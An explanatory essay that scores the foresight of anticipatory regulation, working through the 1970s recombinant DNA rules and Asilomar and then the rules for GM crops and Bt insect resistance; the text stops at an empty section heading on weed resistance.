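# How accurately did anticipatory regulators foresee the harms of past technologies?

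## What is an advance rule, and how can its foresight be scored?

Anticipatory regulation is the writing of rules for a technology before it has caused the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Since the 1970s, governments have written such rules for gene splicing, genetically modified crops, genetic testing, parts of the early internet, drones, nanomaterials and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Each time, officials had to record the harms they feared, and for most of these technologies enough years have passed to compare those fears with what happened. The comparison can help settle a long-running dispute over when to regulate. Supporters of early action argue that waiting means letting people get hurt, and that by then the technology has powerful defenders. Opponents reply that nobody can predict what a new technology will do, so early rules mostly guard against harms that never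 occur and miss the ones that do. Both positions depend on how accurate the forecasts are, which the comparison can test.

### Rules before and after the harm

An advance rule is a binding rule, or a guideline with consequences for noncompliance, that an authority adopts before the harm it targets has occurred on any scale. Lawyers call such rules "ex ante". No statute bound US laboratories to the National Institutes of Health's gene-splicing guidelines of the 1970s, for example. But *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) recounts that the agency made compliance a condition of research funding.

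Most regulation of technology comes after the technology is already in use. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes environmental law as stuck in "catch-up mode", with countries putting millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. A more recent example is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022, which Ahern (2025) argues in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* convinced many regulators that they could no longer leave the crypto sector outside their rules.

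Foresight has to be scored separately for each harm, because the same rule can come before one harm and after another. A city that restricts electric scooters after a string of pavement collisions, but before any scooter battery has caught fire, is reacting to the collisions and forecasting the fires.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why early rules are difficult comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, somebody must know that it has or will have them, and somebody must still be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at once. While a technology is young, a modest decision can redirect it, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify the decision. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become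 costly and slow."

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains the argument with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but change is slow because so many other technologies depend on the car as it is.

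Collingridge concluded that forecasting was hopeless, and that decision-makers should prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice, such as keeping several technical options open. If Collingridge was right that early prediction always fails, there is little point in scoring regulators, since any success would be luck. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some forecast of how likely and how serious mistakes will be. Croy thinks many, perhaps most, technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that how far prediction can reach is an empirical question.

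The reach of regulators' foresight is also likely to vary with the type of harm. Parson points out that a new product often causes harm through familiar flows of energy, materials or pollutants. Prediction is harder when the way a product causes harm is not yet known, as with chlorofluorocarbons before chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. It is harder still when the harm depends on how people respond to the product, as with smartphones and driving. If Parson is right, we would expect regulators to predict physical harms with known causes fairly well and harms that depend on behaviour badly.

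### Sorting the fears

A feared harm is one given as a reason for the rule in its text, its preamble or the official record. Fears that appeared only in newspapers or novels don't count, because the question is what the rule-makers expected. A realized harm is any harm the technology caused that was documented after the rule-makers finished their work. Comparing the feared harms with the realized ones gives five categories.

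| Category | Feared? | Arrived? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | The harm came in roughly the form expected |
| False alarm | Yes | No | Later evidence shows the harm was never likely |
| Prevented harm | Yes | Held down | The cause was real, and the rule itself appears to have made the difference |
| Unresolved | Yes | Unclear | The evidence cannot yet decide between the other categories |
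| Missed harm | No | Yes | The rule's authors did not address it |

A rule does not count as a false alarm here just because no harm occurred. Parson warns that few deaths do not prove that anyone managed a risk well, especially where disasters are rare and large, because the explanation may be luck. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set an even stricter test, which requires "high confidence" in the science showing no harm. They observe that critics of regulation often mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

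A missed harm is one that a rule did not address, even if its writers had thought of it. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drafted safety guidelines for gene splicing, knew about the possibility of germ warfare, but Grace reports that they deliberately left it out. Leaving a danger to others may be sensible, but the rule gets no credit for foresight if that danger materialises.

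A warning of "unforeseen effects on society" in a preamble will match anything that goes wrong, so warnings this vague have to be left unscored.

### Hit rate and coverage

Two numbers summarise the match between fears and events. The hit rate is the share of feared harms that arrived. Coverage is the share of realized harms that the rule-makers had feared. (Weather forecasters use the words differently. In the National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*, "hit rate" means hits divided by all events observed, which is coverage in the sense used here.)

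Suppose a city licenses delivery robots for its pavements, and the council's official record lists eight feared harms: collisions with pedestrians, blocked wheelchair routes, battery fires, stolen parcels, hijacked steering, injured dogs, lost courier jobs and secret filming. Ten years later, the outcomes are as follows.

- Robots have hit pedestrians and blocked wheelchair routes. These are two hits.
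- The city, which insists on certified batteries, has had no battery fires. A neighbouring city with the same robots and no such requirement has had dozens. This is one prevented harm.
- Engineers have shown that the steering has no remote channel to hijack and that the parcel locks defeat any ordinary thief, and vets have found that dogs keep well clear. These are three false alarms.
- Economists still disagree about the courier jobs, and nobody has established what the cameras record. These two stay unresolved.
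- Drivers swerve to avoid the robots, the motors wake people at night, and the wheels crack the paving. Nobody on the council mentioned any of this, so there are three missed harms.

The hit rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The city has suffered five kinds of harm, and the council had feared two of them, so coverage is 40%.

The hit rate understates the foresight of a council whose rules work, because it doesn't count prevented harms as hits. A council that foresaw every danger and prevented them all would have a hit rate of zero. Here, counting the prevented fires as good foresight would raise the rate from 25% to 38%. The hit rate only makes sense alongside the number of prevented harms.

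Both numbers also depend on how finely the harms are divided. If "collisions with pedestrians" is split into collisions with children, with elderly people and with everyone else, and all of these happened, the council now has four hits among ten fears, a hit rate of 40%, and coverage rises to four out of seven, or 57%, although nothing in the city has changed. There is no correct level of detail, so a scorer can at best follow the divisions in the original documents, keep to one level throughout, and distrust any conclusion that a different split would overturn.

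Officials can also increase coverage by listing everything they can think of, but their hit rate will then be low. This may be a reasonable trade when missing an event would have serious consequences. In its guidance on checking forecasts, the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR says that in such cases, as with fog at airports, deliberately forecasting a rare event too often can be justified despite the many false alarms.

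A single accuracy score can be misleading when the event being forecast is rare. In the 1880s, for example, the US tornado forecaster John Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, and claimed to be right more than 95% of the time. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, notes that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings, and another 23 struck without one. In the terms used here, his hit rate was 28% and his coverage was 55%. These figures describe his skill much better than the accuracy score, which was inflated by thousands of correct forecasts of no tornado. An accuracy score can't be calculated for advance rules, because nobody can count the harms that no one feared and that never came.

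### Did the rule work, or was the danger never there?

The hardest judgment is whether a rule prevented a harm or answered a false alarm, because in both cases officials feared a harm, acted, and the harm did not happen. It helps to separate hazard, a thing's capacity to do damage, from exposure, the amount of it that reaches people or nature, because risk requires both. The alarm was false if later research finds no hazard, but the rule prevented harm if the hazard is real and the rule kept exposure low.

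The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a current example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers warned early that machine-learning systems used in decisions about people would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. Lazar writes that the damage so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared. He credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against deploying the worst systems. He may well be right, but someone whose warnings had been wrong could give the same explanation. The same facts would also fit if firms had adopted the systems slowly, or if much of the discrimination goes undetected. Lazar's example concerns warnings rather than a binding rule, but the same puzzle applies to both.

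A few kinds of evidence can show whether a rule prevented a harm or the harm would not have happened anyway. The most useful is a comparison with a place that lacked the rule, such as the neighbouring city without the battery requirement. If officials later relax a rule, a harm it had prevented should then begin to appear. Laboratory work can test the hazard directly, whatever the rule did to exposure. Where none of this evidence exists, the harm should be scored as "unresolved", and a long list of unresolved harms would show how little we can learn from the record.

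### A real risk of a harm that never came

Even a proven false alarm does not show that the rule was a mistake. Grace separates the question of whether the dangers the Asilomar scientists feared existed from whether they were right to worry given what they knew. It can be reasonable to worry about a danger that turns out not to exist. Paul Berg, who led the organisers, told Grace that the committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". People who prepare for a catastrophe they think unlikely have not made a failed prediction if it doesn't happen. Grace rightly adds that those who put the risk lower still predicted better.

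A rule can be worth its cost even if it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a harm would cost society 1,000 units and has a 5% chance of happening, for an expected cost of 50. A rule that costs 20 and halves that chance saves 25 in expectation, a net gain of 5. The chance of avoiding the harm is 95% without the rule and 97.5% with it, so the rule changes the outcome in only one case in 40. Judged case by case, a regulator who always did this calculation correctly would seem to waste the 20 almost every time.

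Critics of precaution can fairly object, though, that the margin is thin. At a 4% chance of harm, the same rule only breaks even, and at 3% it loses 5. The argument for the rule therefore depends on whether the true chance was 5% or 3%. One decade without the harm cannot settle that, because such a decade is very likely in either case.

Even several cases together give little evidence of whether regulators exaggerated a small risk. Suppose regulators say that each of five independent harms has a 5% chance of occurring. If they are right, all five will fail to occur 77% of the time (0.95^5). If they exaggerated tenfold and the true chance is 0.5%, all five will fail to occur 98% of the time. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing none of the harms occur, put only about 56% on exaggeration. The same result would be strong evidence against a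 forecast that gave each harm a 50% chance, because all five would then fail to occur only 3% of the time.

Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for the same difficulty. When *n* trials pass without an event, the risk may still be as high as 3/*n*. At that risk, *n* trials would pass without an event roughly 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk patients out of heart-monitored beds and sees no cardiac arrests; the risk could still be 3%. The rule needs at least 30 observations. For five, a direct calculation puts the upper limit at about 45%, and lowering it to 5% would take around sixty cases without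 an event. These limits also assume that the cases are independent, which is generous, since officials who reason alike will tend to make the same mistakes.

Counting disasters is therefore a weak test of forecasters who feared rare ones. Smaller failures provide better evidence. Parson's favourable verdict on aviation and nuclear power rests partly on the range of lesser failures in both industries, which show how the safeguards behave under strain.

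### Which cases people remember

The cases that come to mind are not a random sample either. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only false negatives, cases where authorities had warnings and did nothing. Hansen and Tickner report that its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. A reader of that volume alone would conclude that regulators are always too slow, the opposite of what the many books on health scares would suggest.

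A better method is to use a list that someone else drew up for another purpose. Allan Mazur did this in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book reviewed in the magazine *Resources*. He took 31 technology controversies from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had catalogued in a 1977 book, and judged them with a generation of hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Even this list includes only alarms that became public controversies, so it leaves out the dangers nobody raised, which are the ones coverage is supposed to catch.

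## Were the dangers behind the 1970s gene-splicing rules real?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. Most early experiments used bacteria, which carry small loops of DNA called plasmids alongside their chromosome. A researcher extracts a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with fragments of DNA from another species. Some of the loops close again with a foreign fragment inside. The researcher then puts the altered plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. Talbot, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), pointed out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the added piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands, so the experiments were not creating hybrids that were half bacterium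 and half frog. By then, such bacteria could already produce insulin and growth hormone.

The worry began in 1971 with a thesis project. Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave it up. Two years later, researchers in California got bacteria to copy animal DNA with a method that many laboratories could use, and the concern spread.

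### From the moratorium to the guidelines

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside cells. The group feared that the new DNA could spread widely and perhaps raise the incidence of cancer, because *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Scientists universally observed the pause, which the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history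 of science.

The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in California, on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers mainly invited people doing or planning such experiments, along with experts on the possible hazards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* reported broad agreement that most of the work should resume, under safeguards that matched each experiment's estimated risk. A few experiments would have to wait, such as those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The safeguards were to start strict and ease as knowledge grew, because many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than the participants suspected.

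An NIH advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and turned these conclusions into guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that its rules were stricter than the conference's recommendations. The rules required researchers to use two kinds of containment together.

- **Physical containment** kept organisms inside the laboratory. Level P1 meant the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory rather than out of it, and at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.
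- **Biological containment** relied on organisms that would survive badly anywhere else. Level EK1 meant *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain that does not usually settle in a healthy gut. For EK2, scientists weakened K-12 or its plasmids further, for instance by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, until laboratory tests put the survival of the inserted DNA outside the laboratory below one in 100 million. EK3 required tests in animals as well.

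Every permitted experiment had both a physical containment level (P) and a biological containment level (EK), so that one could protect against a failure of the other. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) also lists six kinds of experiment that NIH ruled out for the time being. They involved dangerous pathogens, genes for potent toxins, more virulent plant diseases, drug resistance that could undermine treatment, large cultures of bacteria making harmful products, and any deliberate release into the environment. Deliberate release became the central issue for genetically modified crops.

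In its draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH said it wanted to protect laboratory workers, the public and the environment from infection by organisms that might escape. It conceded that the possibility of significant environmental harm was "entirely speculative". It argued that containment made an escape very unlikely and that an escaped organism would probably do little or no harm.

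### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH began to loosen the guidelines within three years. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the sequence of changes.

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for experiments in general, exempted those it judged least hazardous, and added a procedure for further revisions |
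| January 1980 | Lowered containment for some experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered physical containment again and eased the notification rules |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Issued a simplified version, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments |

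In April 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

The first big relaxation relied mostly on expert judgment. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot, England, concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and in most cases less risky. NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations, with a few changes, in its December 1978 revision.

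A direct test of the fear that had stopped Mertz's project came later, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in them. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, first measured how infectious the viral DNA was without its protein coat. When injected into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus particles, although a billionth of a gram or less was typically still enough to infect them. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected. This bears on the original worry because swallowing the material was the most plausible way for a laboratory worker to be exposed.

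The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, then tested spliced DNA. Its committee on recombinant DNA planned the study in 1976 to measure the danger of polyoma DNA joined to a plasmid (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The work took two years and needed a protocol that British regulators would approve. In cultured mouse cells, none of the recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA was as infective as the plain viral DNA, and most were significantly less so.

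These results count heavily against the cancer scenario. Removing the virus's coat had already made it much less infective, and splicing the DNA into other DNA weakened it further. The results do leave gaps, since polyoma is only one virus and a dish of cells is a poor model of a gut full of live bacteria. Cassata and de Chadarevian also found that EMBO's committee designed its risk experiments partly to reduce regulation, because European biologists feared falling behind American ones. But the experiments were still a fair test, since they could have produced a result that embarrassed EMBO, a recombinant more infective than the plain DNA.

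Scientists had worried that gene splicing would break natural barriers between species, with unpredictable effects on evolution. Research later showed that DNA moves between species in nature, which also weakened the case for alarm.

### Harmless organisms or good containment?

NIH's two reasons for confidence lead to different judgments of the regulators' foresight. If containment prevented harm, the danger was real, but if the organisms were harmless anyway, the rules responded to a false alarm.

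Grace reports that the disabled bacteria used for containment were hardier than scientists believed at the time. Scientists usually disabled a strain by removing a gene it needed to make some nutrient, assuming it would starve in a gut or a sewer. But wild *E. coli* live in the same places and still make the nutrient. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group had repeated some of the old experiments and found that the disabled strains survived when the researchers broke open wild bacteria beside them, because the spilled contents fed them. This finding comes from an interview with Church, who had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria and so had a reason to look for flaws in the old one, but the mechanism he describes is simple and plausible.

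Researchers did not always follow the rules. Yi notes that the team that cloned the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco breached the guidelines in its race with competitors. The rules also differed between countries. European researchers worked on one tumour virus in a French laboratory at the P3 containment level, when US rules would have required the stricter P4.

The best test of these fears came when NIH relaxed the rules in 1978, and especially when it exempted *E. coli* K-12 in 1981. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) looked back on twenty years and millions of experiments, most of them by then unregulated and some done in high schools, and found no documented hazard to public health. Scientists in the 1970s had split between those who feared disaster and those who thought recombinant organisms posed no risk, and Berg and Singer wrote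 that the overwhelming view was now that "the latter view was correct." Both had helped organise Asilomar, so they were conceding that their critics had forecast better. Grace names some of those critics, including James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who voted against the organisers' statement at the end of the conference.

The count of safe experiments is not conclusive on its own. By the rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, a million uneventful experiments put the risk of each one below about three in a million, so three accidents in the next million would still be possible. The laboratory work on K-12 and polyoma makes the case for safety convincing because it explains why accidents should not happen.

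The claim that there was "no risk at all" is also too strong. Church told Grace about researchers who modified a mouse poxvirus, expecting a milder version, and got a more harmful one. He thinks an accidental danger to the public is possible but very unlikely, since the organism would also have to escape and survive in the wild. Berg, also speaking to Grace, made a similar exception for people who wanted to clone "really nasty things", which the guidelines had put in a special category. The safe record is weak evidence about that category, because NIH never relaxed the rules for it as it did for ordinary work.

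The feared harms therefore fall into two groups.

| Feared harm | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria with tumour-virus genes spread cancer | False alarm | Spliced polyoma DNA infected mouse cells less readily than plain viral DNA |
| Viruses hidden in animal DNA turn laboratory bacteria into pathogens | False alarm | K-12 is a poor candidate for a pathogen, and no harm followed its exemption |
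| Escaped laboratory bacteria upset ecosystems | False alarm | Genes cross between species naturally, and no harm followed the relaxation |
| Bacteria with genes for potent toxins poison people | Unresolved | The hazard is plausible, and NIH kept such work under special control |
| Drug resistance spreads from laboratory organisms | Unresolved | As for toxins |
| Modified plant pathogens cause worse crop diseases | Unresolved | As for toxins |

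The hit rate for the six feared dangers is zero, and splitting the list more finely would not change it. None of the six clearly counts as a harm that the rules prevented. The three unresolved ones might, but these experiments were never unrestricted in one place and banned in another, so outcomes with and without a ban can't be compared.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. The critics can point to later events in both areas.

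One of the conference's working groups wrote that military uses of gene splicing were perhaps the greatest potential danger and urged governments to ban them by treaty. Berg told Grace that the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. A treaty banning the development and stockpiling of biological weapons was already on its way. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on recombinant weapons to its guidelines but decided against it because it judged that the convention already covered them.

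The committee was right about what the treaty prohibited, but wrong if it expected the treaty to be enough to prevent weapons work. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty, which had no system for checking compliance. After the country collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques in a weapons programme. It is less clear how much this changed the danger. Grace concludes that gene splicing does not appear to have made biological warfare substantially more dangerous. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another since the treaty took effect.

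*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces the debate over human engineering to the late 1950s, when the geneticist Hermann Muller predicted that people would one day copy outstanding individuals by transferring the nucleus of one of their cells into a human egg. West German critics compared such plans to Nazi eugenics. In the 1970s, molecular biologists treated human engineering as separate from splicing DNA in bacteria and accused the public of confusing the two. Brandt notes the irony that worried citizens were repeating scientists' own predictions.

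Berg and Singer said the conference left the subject out because it had little time and the applications were too speculative and distant. They were right that the applications were distant. As late as 1995, they wrote that many scientists thought nobody should attempt heritable changes in humans without clear medical benefit and assured safety. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He used an editing tool that didn't exist in 1975, but the girls could pass the changes on to their children, which critics of genetic engineering had long feared.

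The edited babies count as a missed harm, since He Jiankui exposed children to a risky and unnecessary procedure. The Soviet programme is a harder case because the danger became real, but there are no documented victims of a spliced weapon. Coverage is zero whether or not the programme is counted.

### A cautious rule or a narrow agenda?

In 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar conference, Imperiale and Casadevall defended it as a success. They accepted that fears of monstrous microbes were "greatly overstated", but credited the scientists with pausing, setting limits and loosening them as they learned more. Berg and Singer had made the same argument in 1995, contrasting the guidelines with environmental rules that come only after a disaster or stay in force long after a risk has proved minimal. They thought regulators facing uncertainty in other fields should also start with rules they can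 revise later.

The false alarms still did some harm. Mertz lost a thesis project, many laboratories waited for months, and Watson recalled spending a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. The new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-security facility that was soon obsolete because the rules had loosened. These losses seem small compared with a plausible chance of a new epidemic, especially in 1975, before anyone had the polyoma results. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known better, and Grace found no strong evidence either way.

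Yi describes a long line of critics who think the scientists set the agenda themselves, treating a public question as a technical one and shutting out other people whom the technology would affect. The scientists also had interests to protect. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the effort. One participant later complained that Asilomar had done little or nothing about the influence of big business on universities.

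Self-interest does not explain the laboratory rules very well. Scientists protecting their own work would likely have played down its dangers, and Berg did notice that participants readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. But the conference as a whole overestimated the risks, and NIH then set stricter rules than the scientists had proposed. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for the choice of topics, because the scientists kept the discussion to matters on which they were the experts.

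Baltimore defended that choice to Grace, arguing that Asilomar worked because it stuck to scientific questions and that a similar conference on stem cells would fail because people disagree about them on religious and social grounds. If he is right, a broader agenda might have produced no guidelines at all. NIH's main tool was also a condition on American research grants, which could not have stopped a Soviet weapons laboratory or, decades later, a scientist in China. The critics are right that the dangers lay outside the agenda, but they would also need to show that including them would have led to a rule that could control them.

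The anniversary research also casts doubt on the quick revision of the rules, the part of the story that their defenders like best, because competition helped drive it. EMBO's representative told NIH in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still blocked, and newspapers reported the risk of the US falling behind. NIH issued its first major relaxation a year later, before the polyoma results were published and before it completed a formal plan for assessing the risks in September 1979. The people who wanted looser rules were right about the danger, but competition would have given them the same reasons to want looser rules if they had been wrong.

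## Did the rules for genetically modified crops foresee what went wrong in the fields?

The NIH guidelines of 1976 had temporarily forbidden releasing modified organisms into the environment, so modified crops could not be grown in fields. Once breeders had modified maize and cotton to sell, governments needed rules for growing them on millions of hectares. Most of the genetically modified (GM) crops that went on sale from the mid-1990s had one of two traits. Some make their own insecticide, using genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium that kills certain insects. Others survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop.

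Insects evolved resistance to the crops engineered to kill them, and weeds evolved resistance to the weedkiller that farmers sprayed on crops engineered to survive it. American regulators planned for insect resistance years ahead but did almost nothing about resistant weeds.

### The American and European rules

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) set the American approach. A White House working group had concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, and it wanted to protect the public without holding back "an infant industry". The framework therefore assigned products to agencies by use, with food going to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and plants and the pests that attack them to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The environmental concern described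 in the preamble was that engineered microbes might multiply and establish themselves.

The European Community regulated genetic modification itself. Its 1990 directive required official consent before anyone released a GM organism, because living things reproduce, cross borders and may do irreversible damage. Applicants had to report on toxic or allergenic effects, the transfer of genes to other organisms, and effects on non-target species. The stricter directive that replaced it in 2001 invoked the precautionary principle, limited consents to ten years at a time and required companies to monitor their crops after sale.

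Between the two directives, the EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a Bt sweetcorn for import. People call the halt the de facto moratorium because no law ordered it.

Together, the American and European rules covered five possible harms that can be checked against what later happened: toxic food, allergenic food, damage from genes spreading to wild plants, harm to harmless insects, and pests that evolve resistance.

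### How a refuge slows resistance

EPA could regulate Bt crops because a plant that makes an insecticide counts as a pesticide. The agency treats the toxins as a public good and, according to *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins*, registers them only with a plan for managing resistance. The main requirement is a refuge, an area of ordinary crop where insects are not exposed to the toxin.

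Insects carry two copies of each gene. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a particular gene confers resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive on the Bt crop. Among ten million larvae, about ten will have two resistant copies. If the Bt crop covers every field, only those ten survive. They mate with each other, and all their offspring are resistant.

If farmers leave 20% of the land in ordinary crop, about eight of the eight million larvae on the Bt plants are resistant and survive. The two million larvae in the ordinary crop, the refuge, also survive, and nearly all of them are susceptible. A resistant moth will therefore almost certainly mate with a susceptible one. Their offspring carry only one copy of the resistance gene, so the Bt crop kills them, and the gene's frequency stays at about one copy in 1,000.

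The scheme also needs a strong toxin. In the same example, about 16,000 larvae on the Bt crop carry one copy of the resistance gene. If the dose is too weak and half of them survive, the share of resistance copies triples in one generation. Entomologists therefore call the method the "high-dose/refuge" strategy.

According to Knowable Magazine, Bruce Tabashnik, an entomologist now at the University of Arizona, saw mathematical models in the early 1980s in which a higher dose slowed resistance, and at first he refused to believe them. In the 1990s, when Monsanto showed that its experimental plants killed nearly all of two major pests, entomologists persuaded EPA to adopt the strategy. They did not promise that it would work, and in 1998 Fred Gould of North Carolina State University warned of a "high risk" of rapid adaptation wherever the dose was too low or the refuges too small.

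### What the insects did

Pests evolved resistance, mostly where theory had predicted. In *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*, Tabashnik and Carrière define "practical resistance" as more than half of a population being resistant and the crop protecting the field less well. Each case is one pest species resistant to one toxin in one country. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that cases rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 35 or more, in 11 species and eight countries.

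*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) lists 80 combinations of pest, toxin and country as of August 2024, with practical resistance in 30. In the other 50, the crops were still working or had shown only early signs of trouble. That is better than some experts had forecast in 1997, when models suggested that resistance could appear in as little as three years. Tabashnik told Knowable Magazine that most people, himself included, had expected resistance "really quickly".

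Comparing how three countries handled the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, helps show whether refuges delayed resistance or some insects were simply slow to adapt. American growers kept refuges for the first ten years, and no resistance appeared. Planes then released sterile moths to eliminate the remaining population, and in 2018 USDA declared the pest eradicated from the United States. In India, where refuges were scarce, the insect became resistant to two toxins in under ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. The countries differ in other ways, but the reversal in China is hard to explain without the refuges.

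The worst American failure came after EPA overruled some of its scientific advisers. In 2003 Monsanto began selling maize with a toxin against the corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the roots. Because the toxin fell short of a high dose, these advisers wanted farmers to plant the maize on no more than half their land and keep the rest as a refuge of ordinary maize. Monsanto and some farmers objected, and EPA allowed 80%, and later 95% for versions with additional toxins. In 2009 farmers found plants toppling in the wind because rootworms had eaten through the roots. An EPA official told Knowable Magazine that the agency had to consider what farmers would actually do. That is a fair point, since in a survey by the entomologist Dominic Reisig only about 40% of growers in eastern North Carolina said they planted the refuge, and he thinks some of them were lying.

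Even the successes may not last. The European corn borer was not known to resist Bt maize anywhere until 2018, when researchers found resistance in Nova Scotia. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports that monitoring from 2019 to 2023 found populations in Canada resistant to two more toxins. In the United States, the only Bt toxin that still works reliably against the cotton bollworm shows early signs of failing.

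Forecasters clearly foresaw that insects would develop resistance, and they also knew which conditions would bring it on. EPA deserves somewhat less credit than its advisers because it accepted the theory but then permitted planting that the theory ruled out.

### Why weeds escaped the rules

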